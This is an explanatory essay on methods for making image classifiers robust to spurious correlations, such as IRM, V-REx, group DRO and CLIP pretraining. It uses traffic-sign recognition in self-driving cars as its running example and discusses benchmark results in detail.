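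A recent variant needs no group labels. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) transforms a network's features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance before fitting the last layer. Without this step, a feature with large values can separate the classes with small weights, and training penalises large weights. If a spurious feature has 25 times the variance of the core feature, the penalty for relying on it to the same extent is 25 times smaller. Whitening removes that advantage, and it improved robustness on standard benchmarks. It cannot help when the spurious feature is more accurate than the core feature, as in the example with two speed limits, because whitening does not change how often the scenery predicts the correct label.

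### Features that work the same way everywhere

The country or camera an image came from is easier to record than the scenery behind each sign, but grouping images this way may not help group DRO much. Suppose the training images come from two regions, and the scenery matches the label in 95% of images in one region and 92% in the other. With the regions as groups, the scenery rule has errors of 5% and 8%, and the symbol rule has an error of 10% in both. Group DRO therefore selects the scenery rule, which has the lower worst-group error. This protects only against changes in the mixture of the two regions, and the scenery matches the label in at least 92% of images in any such mixture.

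IRM makes use of the fact that the match differs between regions at all. Arjovsky and colleagues divide a model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. The ideal version is

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e

IRM's condition requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment, given the features. With cross-entropy loss, this means the same features must imply the same probability of each label everywhere. Houses behind a sign imply a 95% probability of "50" in one region and 92% in the other, so no single classifier that relies on the houses is optimal in both. A symbol that looks like 50 implies a 90% probability of "50" in both regions, so IRM can keep the symbol. With zero-one loss, the houses would also meet the condition, because the best prediction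 from them is "50" in both regions.

Checking this condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment after each change to the representation. The practical version lets Φ produce the final score and multiplies it by a number w, fixed at 1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + c · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

where c sets the strength of the penalty. If making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in one environment, the slope there is not zero. A network that follows the scenery with 93.5% confidence is too cautious in the first region and too confident in the second, and the slopes are about −0.04 and 0.04. A network that follows the symbol with 90% confidence has a slope of 0 in both.

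Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the best rule based on shape is right 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. ERM was right on 87.4% of training images and 17.1% of test images. IRM was right on 70.8% of training images and 66.9% of test images, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network trained on grey digits.

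The practical penalty is weaker than the ideal condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studied models with two binary features, like the symbol and the scenery. The core feature was right 90% of the time, while the spurious feature was right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% in the test. With squared-error loss, ideal IRM had a test loss of 0.18, ERM 0.28 and practical IRM 0.38. All three gave the same answers and so were equally accurate, but practical IRM let the spurious feature affect the model's confidence even more than ERM did. That would matter in a car that slows down when the model's confidence is low.

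Adding more environments does not solve this problem, because the mixed rule satisfies the practical penalty no matter how often the spurious feature is right. In the two-region example, the mixed rule also has a lower average training loss than the symbol alone (about 0.11 compared with 0.18), so practical IRM with this loss would select the mixed rule.

### Penalising unequal risks

V-REx compares the risks themselves. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the environment risks to the training objective. Written with the mean risk, it is

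minimise over h: mean of Rₑ(h) + b · variance of Rₑ(h)

With b = 0 and environments of equal size, this is ERM. In the two regions, the scenery rule has risks of 0.05 and 0.08, which gives a mean of 0.065 and a variance of 0.000225. The symbol rule has a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0. The symbol rule therefore wins only if

0.065 + 0.000225b > 0.10

which requires b to exceed about 156. The original formula uses the sum of the risks instead of the mean, and the threshold is then about 311. The table shows how the threshold depends on the difference between the regions.

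| Scenery matches label in the two regions | Mean risk of scenery rule | Variance | Smallest b that favours the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 0.050 | 0 | none |
| 95% and 94% | 0.055 | 0.000025 | 1,800 |
| 95% and 92% | 0.065 | 0.000225 | 156 |
| 95% and 88% | 0.085 | 0.001225 | 12 |

The training environments must therefore differ in the strength of the spurious correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset do not differ in this way. Shuffling images from different sources destroys the information the method needs. Splitting the data by an arbitrary property can create differences, but it may also introduce new spurious correlations. An engineer would gain more from filming in another region than from doubling the amount of footage from the same one.

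Each environment also needs enough images. With 100 images per region, a rule with a true error rate of 10% in both regions would show slightly different error rates by chance, and their variance would average 0.00045, twice the variance that is supposed to identify the scenery rule. With 10,000 images per region, the variance due to chance would average 0.0000045.

The name "risk extrapolation" comes from a related version that extends group DRO beyond the training environments. If scenery matched the label 95% of the time in one region and 92% in another, the match might fall further in a third. Below 90%, the symbol rule makes fewer errors, so a model chosen for the worst of these imagined regions follows the symbol. On Colored MNIST, group DRO with the two training environments as groups reached 22.3% test accuracy, compared with 68.7% for V-REx. Krueger and colleagues note that some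 of the results in this comparison used settings tuned on the test environment, which an engineer preparing for an unknown country could not do.

V-REx works poorly when some environments are harder than others. Suppose fog is common in one region, so that the symbol rule has an error of 14% there and 6% in the other. The variance of its error is then 0.0016, seven times that of the scenery rule, so raising b increasingly favours the scenery rule. IRM can handle this if the image shows how blurred the sign is, because a sign with a given amount of blur is equally hard to read in both regions, even though blurred signs are more common in one.

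### Objections and replies

Two environments cannot rule out every spurious feature. Suppose lamp posts also predict the speed limit, matching the label in 92% of images in the first region and 95% in the second, while the scenery matches it in 95% and 92%. A rule that gives both features equal weight and guesses when they disagree has an error of 6.5% in both regions. It satisfies the ideal IRM condition and its error has zero variance across the regions, yet it fails wherever the scenery and lamp posts are uninformative.

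*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, for linear models with unlimited data, IRM finds the best model that uses only the core features if there are more environments than spurious features. With the same number or fewer, its solution relies on spurious features. Twenty independent spurious features would therefore require at least 21 environments.

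Arjovsky and colleagues had already acknowledged that their guarantee needs many environments, but said that two were often enough in experiments. Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature, so it is weak evidence for street scenes. The guarantee also covers only linear models, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes a version for nonlinear ones.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some nonlinear models pass the IRM test almost perfectly without being robust. Such a model behaves like the ideal one on images similar to those in training and like an ERM model on almost everything else. If the spurious correlation is reversed in a distant environment, the model's accuracy there is almost zero. The proof extends to methods like V-REx, but it shows only that such models exist, not how often training finds them.

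*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a more practical way for a network to avoid the penalty. If the network's features reveal which environment an image came from, images from two environments never have the same features, so the condition that equal features imply equal label probabilities holds trivially. In the paper's modified Colored MNIST, one class made up 90% of the first training environment and 10% of the second, so recognising the environment predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once colour was a strong enough clue to the environment.

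Their remedy adds a second penalty, which makes the features of each class overlap across environments. It considerably improved accuracy on their dataset. However, Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching features can fail when a class actually looks different in different environments. This may be true of stop signs from two countries.

For many road conditions, there may be no reason to prefer IRM to ERM. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how much data the two methods need. Under covariate shift, both approach the same solution as the data grow, and they need similar numbers of examples. The change from day to night is a covariate shift, so the result covers an important part of driving.

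IRM does better than ERM when the spurious feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. ERM then remains biased even with unlimited data, whereas IRM comes close to the right solution for the linear and polynomial models in the analysis. The number of examples IRM needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the amount by which the model may violate the invariance condition. The number of environments must grow as well, and is on the order of 100 for a polynomial of degree 2 with ten inputs.

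Sign recognition can involve either case. People label a clear image of a sign by looking at the symbol, so the image determines the label and ERM has a good chance of working with enough varied data. But if annotators label a distant, blurred sign using a later, closer frame, the label contains information that the blurred image lacks. The scenery then adds real evidence in some regions and misleading evidence in others, and environment labels can help.

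Krueger and colleagues reply that V-REx, unlike IRM, can also help under covariate shift. They varied how common certain digits, classes or shades of colour were across the environments of Colored MNIST, and tried 340 combinations of settings for each case. When the environments differed strongly, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx beat it in only 2% to 24% of trials. On four datasets from DomainBed, a standard test suite, ERM, IRM and V-REx scored about the same.

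Any method has to assume something about future environments. Jakobsen (2021) derives conditions under which a model can generalise to data altered by outside intervention, and proves that several of them are necessary (*Causality and Generalizability*). An engineer therefore has to judge whether a new country will differ from the training countries in the same ways that those countries differ from one another.

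### Benchmarks that disagree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results for 22 methods and found that the best method often differs between benchmarks. This makes it hard for an engineer to choose among these methods from their test results. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, another image benchmark. Last-layer retraining, for example, ranked first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++.

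Their later table of the best method on each benchmark lists a different winner for Waterbirds, LISA, which is a relative of mixup. For Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, the best method is reweighting. The best method can therefore change even when only the backgrounds do, so a method's rank on Waterbirds is weak evidence of how it would rank on traffic signs.

Bell and colleagues argue that a useful benchmark should make ERM fail on some groups, separate good methods from bad ones, and agree with other benchmarks of the same kind. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, met none of these requirements. To decide which benchmarks are of the same kind, they train one model by ERM and another by reweighting. They then calculate

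K = log( likelihood of the worst group's labels under reweighting / the same likelihood under ERM )

A high K means the spurious correlation is a main source of difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for both Waterbirds and Citybirds, and −0.47 for NICO++.

Their advice is to calculate K for one's own data and rely on the benchmark with the closest value, but calculating K requires group labels, so an engineer without them cannot follow it. K was also low for Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from different parts of the world. Poor accuracy in a new region can therefore have little to do with spurious features, in which case methods that target them may not help. When a model does poorly on a new country's signs, a likely alternative cause is that its training data did not cover them.

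### Labels that a driving dataset can supply

A car can record many labels automatically. Its position gives the country and, with a map, the type of road. Its clock and position give the height of the sun. The car can also record which camera and software version it has, and whether the wipers are on. ACDC labels its images as fog, night, rain or snow, so these conditions can serve as groups or environments.

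The car's log does not record other properties, such as scenery, stickers, dirt, shadows and branches in front of a sign, so someone has to look at the image to label them. The US regulator's questions to Tesla about its training data concern this kind of label.

Detection also requires choosing how to group objects, because one image can contain many. An engineer could treat all objects at night as one group or give trucks at night their own. The tests by Mahin and colleagues suggest a separate group for trucks at night, since the detectors lost far more accuracy at night on trucks than on cars.

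Dividing the data into finer groups soon leaves too few images in each. Ten countries, four kinds of weather, day and night, and 43 sign types give 3,440 combinations. Spread evenly, the 51,840 images of the German benchmark would put about 15 in each group. With so few images, the guarantee for ERM has a margin of 35 percentage points in each group, even for a single model chosen in advance. In real data, many groups would be empty, and no weighting can make up for missing images. It is more practical to start with a few groups that differ greatly in accuracy, then collect more images for the worst of them.

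### When nobody knows the relevant group

The labels need not match the spurious feature exactly. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for lipstick and added four unrelated properties, such as glasses and smiling, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. A map that separates towns from open country might therefore work in place of labels for the scenery behind each sign.

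Group labels unrelated to the spurious feature do not protect against reliance on it. If the groups are two cameras and the scenery matches the class in 95% of images from each, a rule that classifies by scenery has a 5% error in both groups, and training still selects it. IRM and V-REx also fail here, because the correlation is the same for both cameras.

An alternative is to use a trained model to find the exceptions, a line of work that includes *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024). In the simplest version, an engineer trains one network by ERM, then trains a second with more weight on the images that the first got wrong. If the first network follows the scenery in the example with two speed limits, it misclassifies 500 of 10,000 images. The symbol gives the right answer on 450 of these, so the second network is pushed towards using the symbol,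 but the extra weight also increases the influence of the other 50, where the symbol is misleading too, and of any mislabelled images.

The first network must not memorise the exceptions in its training data. The ERM networks that fitted all of Waterbirds made no training errors, so they would have flagged no examples. Stopping training early avoids this, but the engineer has to decide when to stop and how much extra weight to give the flagged examples. Holstege and colleagues note that some methods of this kind still need group labels in the validation set, and that only a few need no group labels at all. If snow-covered signs are not labelled in the validation set, an engineer cannot tell which settings work best for them.

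## Why is ordinary training so hard to beat on benchmarks?

Group DRO, IRM and V-REx have all beaten ERM on tests built to expose reliance on a spurious feature, but most of that advantage disappears on a wider range of tests. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets that each contain several environments. The paper compared nine methods under the same conditions and found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as the methods designed for distribution shift. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

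This seriously challenges the case against ERM. If methods designed for new environments do no better there than ordinary training, a carmaker has little reason to use them.

### Leaving out one environment

DomainBed tests each method on an environment that was not in its training data. One of its datasets, PACS, contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A researcher trains a model on three styles and tests it on the fourth, repeats this with each style as the test, and averages the four accuracies.

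The hard part is choosing the settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, because results depend heavily on them. DomainBed offers three selection rules:

- Hold back 20% of the images from each training environment, and pick the settings with the highest accuracy on those images.
- Leave out each training environment in turn, train on the others, and pick the settings that do best on the environments left out.
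- Pick the settings that do best on images from the test environment itself.

Tuning on test images raises scores, but an engineer preparing for an unknown country cannot do it. For ERM, *SAND-mask* (2021) lists an accuracy of 46.1% on wildlife photographs from new camera locations when tuning uses held-back training images, and 53.0% when it uses test images. ERM's average over all seven datasets rises from 66.6% to 68.7%. A researcher who tuned a new method on test images and ERM on held-back training images could therefore report a gain of about 2 points even if the methods were equally good.

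Luck can account for part of such a gain. Suppose 20 settings of a method all have a true accuracy of 84%, and chance shifts each measured result by about 1 point. On average, the best of the 20 results will be about 85.9%.

The weakness of the realistic rules is that they can cancel the benefit of a method. In the example with two regions, a model trained with V-REx relies on the symbol only if the penalty is strong enough. The scenery rule makes fewer errors than the symbol rule on held-back images from these regions, so an engineer who tunes on those images will pick a weaker penalty, and the model will rely on the scenery. Leaving out one region does not help, because the variance of the risk is zero when only one region remains, so the penalty has no effect at any strength. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a strategy for choosing its settings is incomplete.

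Published results for IRM on Colored MNIST show how much such details can matter. When colour matched the label in only 10% of test images, Arjovsky and colleagues measured an accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the same colour frequencies, Behnam and Wang measured 21.3% in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), and Zheng and Teng measured 15.2% in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026). The experiments differ in more than tuning, so the selection rule may explain only part of the spread.

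### Recent scores on PACS

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for many methods under the rule that uses held-back training images. The table gives the accuracy of three of them, all using a ResNet-50, on each PACS style after training on the other three styles.

| Method | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
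|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2% | 76.0% | 95.9% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 83.0% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| SAGM | 87.5% | 80.7% | 96.4% | 81.0% | 86.4% |

SAGM steers training towards weights where small changes barely raise the loss. It beats ERM by 2.6 points but takes twice as long to train. Part of this lead may depend on the baseline, since *SAND-mask* reports 85.5% for ERM under the same selection rule. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a small transformer also raises ERM to 86.2%, close to SAGM's score.

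Nguyen and colleagues' method reaches 90.9% with that transformer. It sends each image through a weighted mixture of six small subnetworks and aligns features only between environments that rely on the same subnetwork. ERM with the same six subnetworks reaches 89.1%, so 2.9 points of the 4.7-point gain come from the network's design and 1.8 from the new training objective. Aligning features across all environments lowers accuracy to 87.1%, which suggests that requiring features to be common to every environment can discard useful information.

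Behnam and Wang's gain over ERM may depend on how much of the network they trained. Their method tries three kinds of invariance and favours the one that the data violate least. With a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18, it scored 64.3% on PACS and ERM scored 62.2%. When they fine-tuned the whole network, it scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%.

That second comparison covers only photographs, the easiest style, on which the fixed network already reached 93% to 94%. It does not show whether the gain on sketches, from 37.6% to 40.5%, would remain after fine-tuning. Behnam and Wang also chose the strength of their penalty by accuracy on the test environment. This favours their method over ERM, which has no such penalty to tune.

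### Accuracy on the line

A second finding supports ordinary training. In 2021, *Accuracy on the Line* compared many models on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a task of estimating an object's position. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually had higher OOD accuracy too, and the points lay close to a straight line after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy)

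Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a is 2, a model with 84% in-distribution accuracy has about 69% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% has about 84%.

If this relation always held, an engineer could improve the ordinary test score and expect better results at night or abroad. It would also suggest that spurious features do little harm in practice. In the example with two speed limits, the scenery rule is more accurate than the symbol rule on familiar roads but less accurate where the scenery is uninformative. If such features were common and harmful, the line should often slope downwards.

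The relation can be used to rank models, but it does not close the performance gap between familiar and new conditions. It was also unreliable among the 50 copies of one network that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

### Subsets where better models do worse

As models become more accurate on familiar images, their accuracy on a new test set can rise overall but fall on part of it. Suppose that model A is right on 90% of familiar images and model B on 95%. Of 10,000 new images, 8,000 have ordinary scenery, and A is right on 85% of them and B on 92%. The other 2,000 have misleading scenery, and A is right on 60% of them and B on 45%. B is more accurate on the new images overall, at 82.6% compared with 80%, even though it makes 1,100 errors on the misleading images and A makes 800.

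Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a procedure called OODSelect to find such subsets without labels for the spurious feature:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models of different designs on the same data, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each new image correctly.
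3. Choose a subset size S and give every new image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do as badly as possible, relative to the others, on the selected images.
5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The search minimises

corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on selected images) + c · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

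where the correlation is taken across models after the same change of scale, and the second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size.

The table gives some of the results. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line.

| New images | Number | Correlation, all images | Selected subset | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
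| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 |
| Wildlife, new camera location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | about 8% | −0.33 |

Salaudeen and colleagues ran several controls to check whether their search had found images with a negative correlation by chance. Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong usually showed a weak one. The reversal on chest X-rays persisted, though it was weaker, when the models used for selection and for testing came from different families.

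The selected subsets differ from the rest of the data in some recognisable ways. Among the wildlife photographs, the selected images included partly hidden animals and infrared images, while the excluded ones included centred bobcats in daylight, like those in the training data. On the X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. But one such condition was present in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, so it only weakly distinguishes the subset.

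The evidence for the reversal is stronger for some datasets than others. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less than they affect ordinary correlation. For a subset of 50,000 chest X-rays, the rank correlation was −0.87, close to the ordinary correlation of −0.83. For the 60,000 slides from hospital 5, it was +0.28, so the reversal there depends on the choice of correlation measure.

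The size of a subset can also exaggerate the problem, because correlation measures the direction of a relation, not the size of the differences. Suppose every model gets 900 of 1,000 selected images right, and better models do steadily worse on the other 100. The correlation across all 1,000 images is then close to −1, though only 100 show the effect. Mislabelled test images can add to the effect, since better models disagree with wrong labels more often.

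Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the paper, says in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations support a weaker claim, that better models tend to do worse on these subsets. They are still enough to show that an upward line for the whole test set does not rule out harm from spurious features.

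### Tests that cannot expose a spurious feature

A benchmark can also lack the harmful change. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions that a distribution shift must meet to reveal reliance on spurious features. Accuracy on the line disappears when a test meets these conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show it, so they conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

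In the example with two speed limits, the wrong model can score higher on the test. If the scenery matches the label in 93% of the test region's images, the scenery rule scores 93% and the symbol rule 90%. The riskier rule then ranks first, even though the test images are new and come from another region. The symbol rule ranks first only if the scenery matches the label in fewer than 90% of the images.

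*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where new environments look different, from correlation shift, where the link between a feature and the label changes. Much of the research on new environments has used datasets dominated by diversity shift. PACS seems to test mainly diversity shift, since a sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one but doesn't necessarily have a misleading background.

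Defenders of ERM can argue that rejecting a benchmark on the grounds that ordinary accuracy predicts success on it is circular. If natural datasets rarely contain a harmful change in correlation, such changes may be rare in use as well. This argument is reasonable for a product whose maker cares about average accuracy, but weaker for a car, because a rare change can still cause a crash, and the people who collected the benchmark may never have visited the places where such changes occur. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen argues that some critical uses need more protection against spurious correlations than standard training on very large datasets provides.

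Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building better tests by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change one part of a situation. For traffic signs, an example would be a city lowering its speed limit from 50 to 30. The numbers on the signs would change but the houses around them would not, so a model that relies on the scenery would start to fail.

### Wrong labels can reverse the line

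When training labels contain errors, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy can have lower OOD accuracy across a whole test set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious feature. With correct labels, in-distribution and OOD accuracy rose together. When the researchers corrupted each label with a probability of 50% and trained until the networks fitted every label, the relation reversed.

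Both conditions were needed to reverse the relation. Networks that did not fit all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early, still showed a positive relation, though a weaker one than with correct labels. The spurious feature alone did not reverse it either. On Colored MNIST, the relation also reversed only at higher levels of label noise.

A network can fit a wrongly labelled image only by using accidental details, as it does when memorising exceptions. Each detail may have little effect on the network's predictions for familiar images, but if conditions change many details at once, the small effects can add up to an error.

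Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier. For an image that the classifier assigns to the positive class, the probability that the shift changes the answer is at least

1 − exp(−Γ), with Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

where k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. The shift pushes against those weights with an average strength γ and a random spread σ, and C is the largest score the classifier gives any positive image. The theorem applies when C is at most kτγ.

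If all the weights have size 0.1, with γ = 0.3, σ = 1 and C = 1, then at least 22% of such images change class with 50 irrelevant features, at least 86% with 100, and at least 99.8% with 200.

More data can therefore reduce OOD accuracy. In a simulation with a fixed share of wrong labels, a larger training set raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because it contained more wrong labels to fit. The satellite experiment used a label noise rate of 50%, far higher than a carmaker should accept, so it cannot be used to predict the size of the effect in driving data, but it does give engineers a reason to check their labels.

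### More varied training environments help ERM

The choice of training environments can matter more than the choice of method. Zheng and Teng trained ERM on two versions of Colored MNIST and tested both models on images where colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was 28.3% when colour matched the label in 90% and 80% of the images in the two training environments, and 49.5% when it matched in 90% and 50%.

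This is a large improvement, but 49.5% is still no better than guessing between two classes. A network trained on grey digits reached 64.5% in the same test. The gain also came with a drop in accuracy, from 83.6% to 76.3%, in the environment with a 90% match.

Zheng and Teng attribute the improvement to the larger difference between the environments. That difference cannot affect ERM directly, because ERM pools the images without regard to which environment they came from. Two equally large environments with matches of 90% and 50% produce the same mixture as two with 70% each. ERM was affected by the fall in the average match from 85% to 70%, which is below the 75% accuracy of the best rule based on shape. Their theorem does not establish their explanation, because it assumes only an upper limit on the differences between environments, which identical environments also satisfy.

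In the example with two speed limits, an engineer can make ERM rely on the symbol rather than the scenery by adding an equal number of images from a second region, provided the scenery matches the label in fewer than 85% of them. This works even if the engineer does not know that scenery is the spurious feature.

This helps explain why ERM does well on some benchmarks, but environment labels can still be useful. In the more varied version of Colored MNIST, IRM reached 57.4%, about 8 points more than ERM. In the less varied version, IRM scored 15.2%, about 13 points less than ERM.

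### What an average score can tell a carmaker

An average OOD score is useful for comparing models that will meet the same mixture of conditions as the test. It also limits the error on any part of that mixture:

error on a subset ≤ average error / the subset's share of the images

A model's average error tightly limits its error on a subset of the images only when that subset is large. If the average error is 4%, the error on a condition that makes up half of the images can be at most 8%. But if snow makes up 5% of the images, the error in snow can be as high as 80%, so the model could misread most signs in snow and still have the same average. A carmaker therefore needs a separate result for each condition that matters, with enough images to make each result reliable.

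Accuracy is harder to predict in an environment that wasn't tested. ERM's four PACS scores average 83.8% but range from 76.0% to 95.9%. If the four styles were a random sample of possible styles, a standard 95% prediction interval for accuracy on a fifth would extend down to about 51%. More images of the same four styles would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of styles. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing on several unseen environments instead of one.

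Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled images cannot yet replace these tests. *ODP Bench* (2025) found that most current methods work well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. To learn how well a model reads signs in a new country, a carmaker has to collect and label some images there, and keep them out of training and the choice of settings.

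## How much do large pretrained models help?

An engineer can also change the network that training starts from, rather than the training method. Many of the networks in earlier sections started from weights trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million images paired with text. In a 2026 test on traffic signs from places left out of fine-tuning, CLIP classified 93.5% of images correctly, compared with 89.0% for a ResNet-50. Pretraining therefore helps, but it is harder to tell why. Without fine-tuning, CLIP is almost useless on traffic signs.

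### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how closely they point in the same direction. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on batches of N images and their N texts. Let s_ij be the similarity between image i and text j. The loss for image i is

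−ln( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij/τ) )

where τ is a learned number that controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. The loss is low when the image is much more similar to its own text than to the others. A second loss matches each text to the N images in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two. This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that must pick the right text out of N, and N was 32,768. Like ERM, CLIP's training minimises an average loss over its training data, but the data are far more varied.

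CLIP can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot recognition. The engineer writes a text for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and CLIP chooses the class whose text is most similar to the image. Suppose there are only two classes, and the similarity is 0.30 for a 50 sign and 0.28 for an 80 sign. With τ = 0.01, the odds are exp(2) to 1, so CLIP gives "50" a probability of 88%. The text encoder runs only once per class, and its outputs serve as the weights of the last layer of an ordinary classifier.

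Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet test photographs, about as many as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. They also reported that zero-shot CLIP is weak at recognising German traffic signs, probably because text on the web rarely names the exact type of sign in a photograph.

### Signs from countries left out of fine-tuning

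Zhao and colleagues tested 19 models on TS-1M, their collection of sign images in 454 categories. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of ten target datasets, using training data that excluded the target and its region. For MTSD, which covers the whole world, they excluded only MTSD itself.

The table shows accuracy on the targets for three of the models. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network than ResNet-50, and both started from ImageNet weights.

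| Target left out | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 92.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Germany | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Iran | 91.4% | 91.9% | 94.5% |
| Turkey | 90.2% | 93.0% | 97.7% |
| Poland | 84.6% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| Belgium | 95.1% | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| Russia | 93.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| MTSD (worldwide) | 85.0% | 87.1% | 90.6% |
| Slovenia | 85.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| United States | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
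| Average, weighted by test images | 89.0% | 91.4% | 93.5% |

CLIP had the highest accuracy of all 19 models on every target except Germany. Its average error was 6.5%, compared with 11.0% for ResNet-50. But ConvNeXt, which was not trained on text, achieved just over half of this improvement. CLIP's lead over ConvNeXt was only about 0.2 points in Russia and the United States, but 11 points in Poland.

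On German signs, 16 of the 19 models scored between 94% and 95%, so a better network made almost no difference. The remaining errors may have a common cause, such as German images that do not fit the merged list of categories.

CLIP's lead was larger on rare signs. Zhao and colleagues counted a category as rare if it had fewer than 40 test images. These categories also have fewer than about 180 training images, counting altered copies. The training data for this test included all countries. ResNet-50 classified 83.8% of the rare signs correctly, ConvNeXt 87.8% and CLIP 92.9%. On signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, the three scored 87.7%, 90.9% and 93.1%.

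### How far the benchmark supports CLIP

When the test images came from the same sources as the training images, ResNet-50 scored 92.6%, ConvNeXt 94.3% and CLIP 95.3%. Their average scores on the left-out targets were 3.6, 2.9 and 1.8 points lower, respectively. These differences are unreliable estimates of the effect of new places because the two averages use different images. For example, CLIP scored higher on Belgian signs after training without them (96.2%) than on the ordinary test set, but this does not mean that leaving out Belgium helped. A proper control would be to fine-tune a second CLIP model on all countries and test both models on the same Belgian images.

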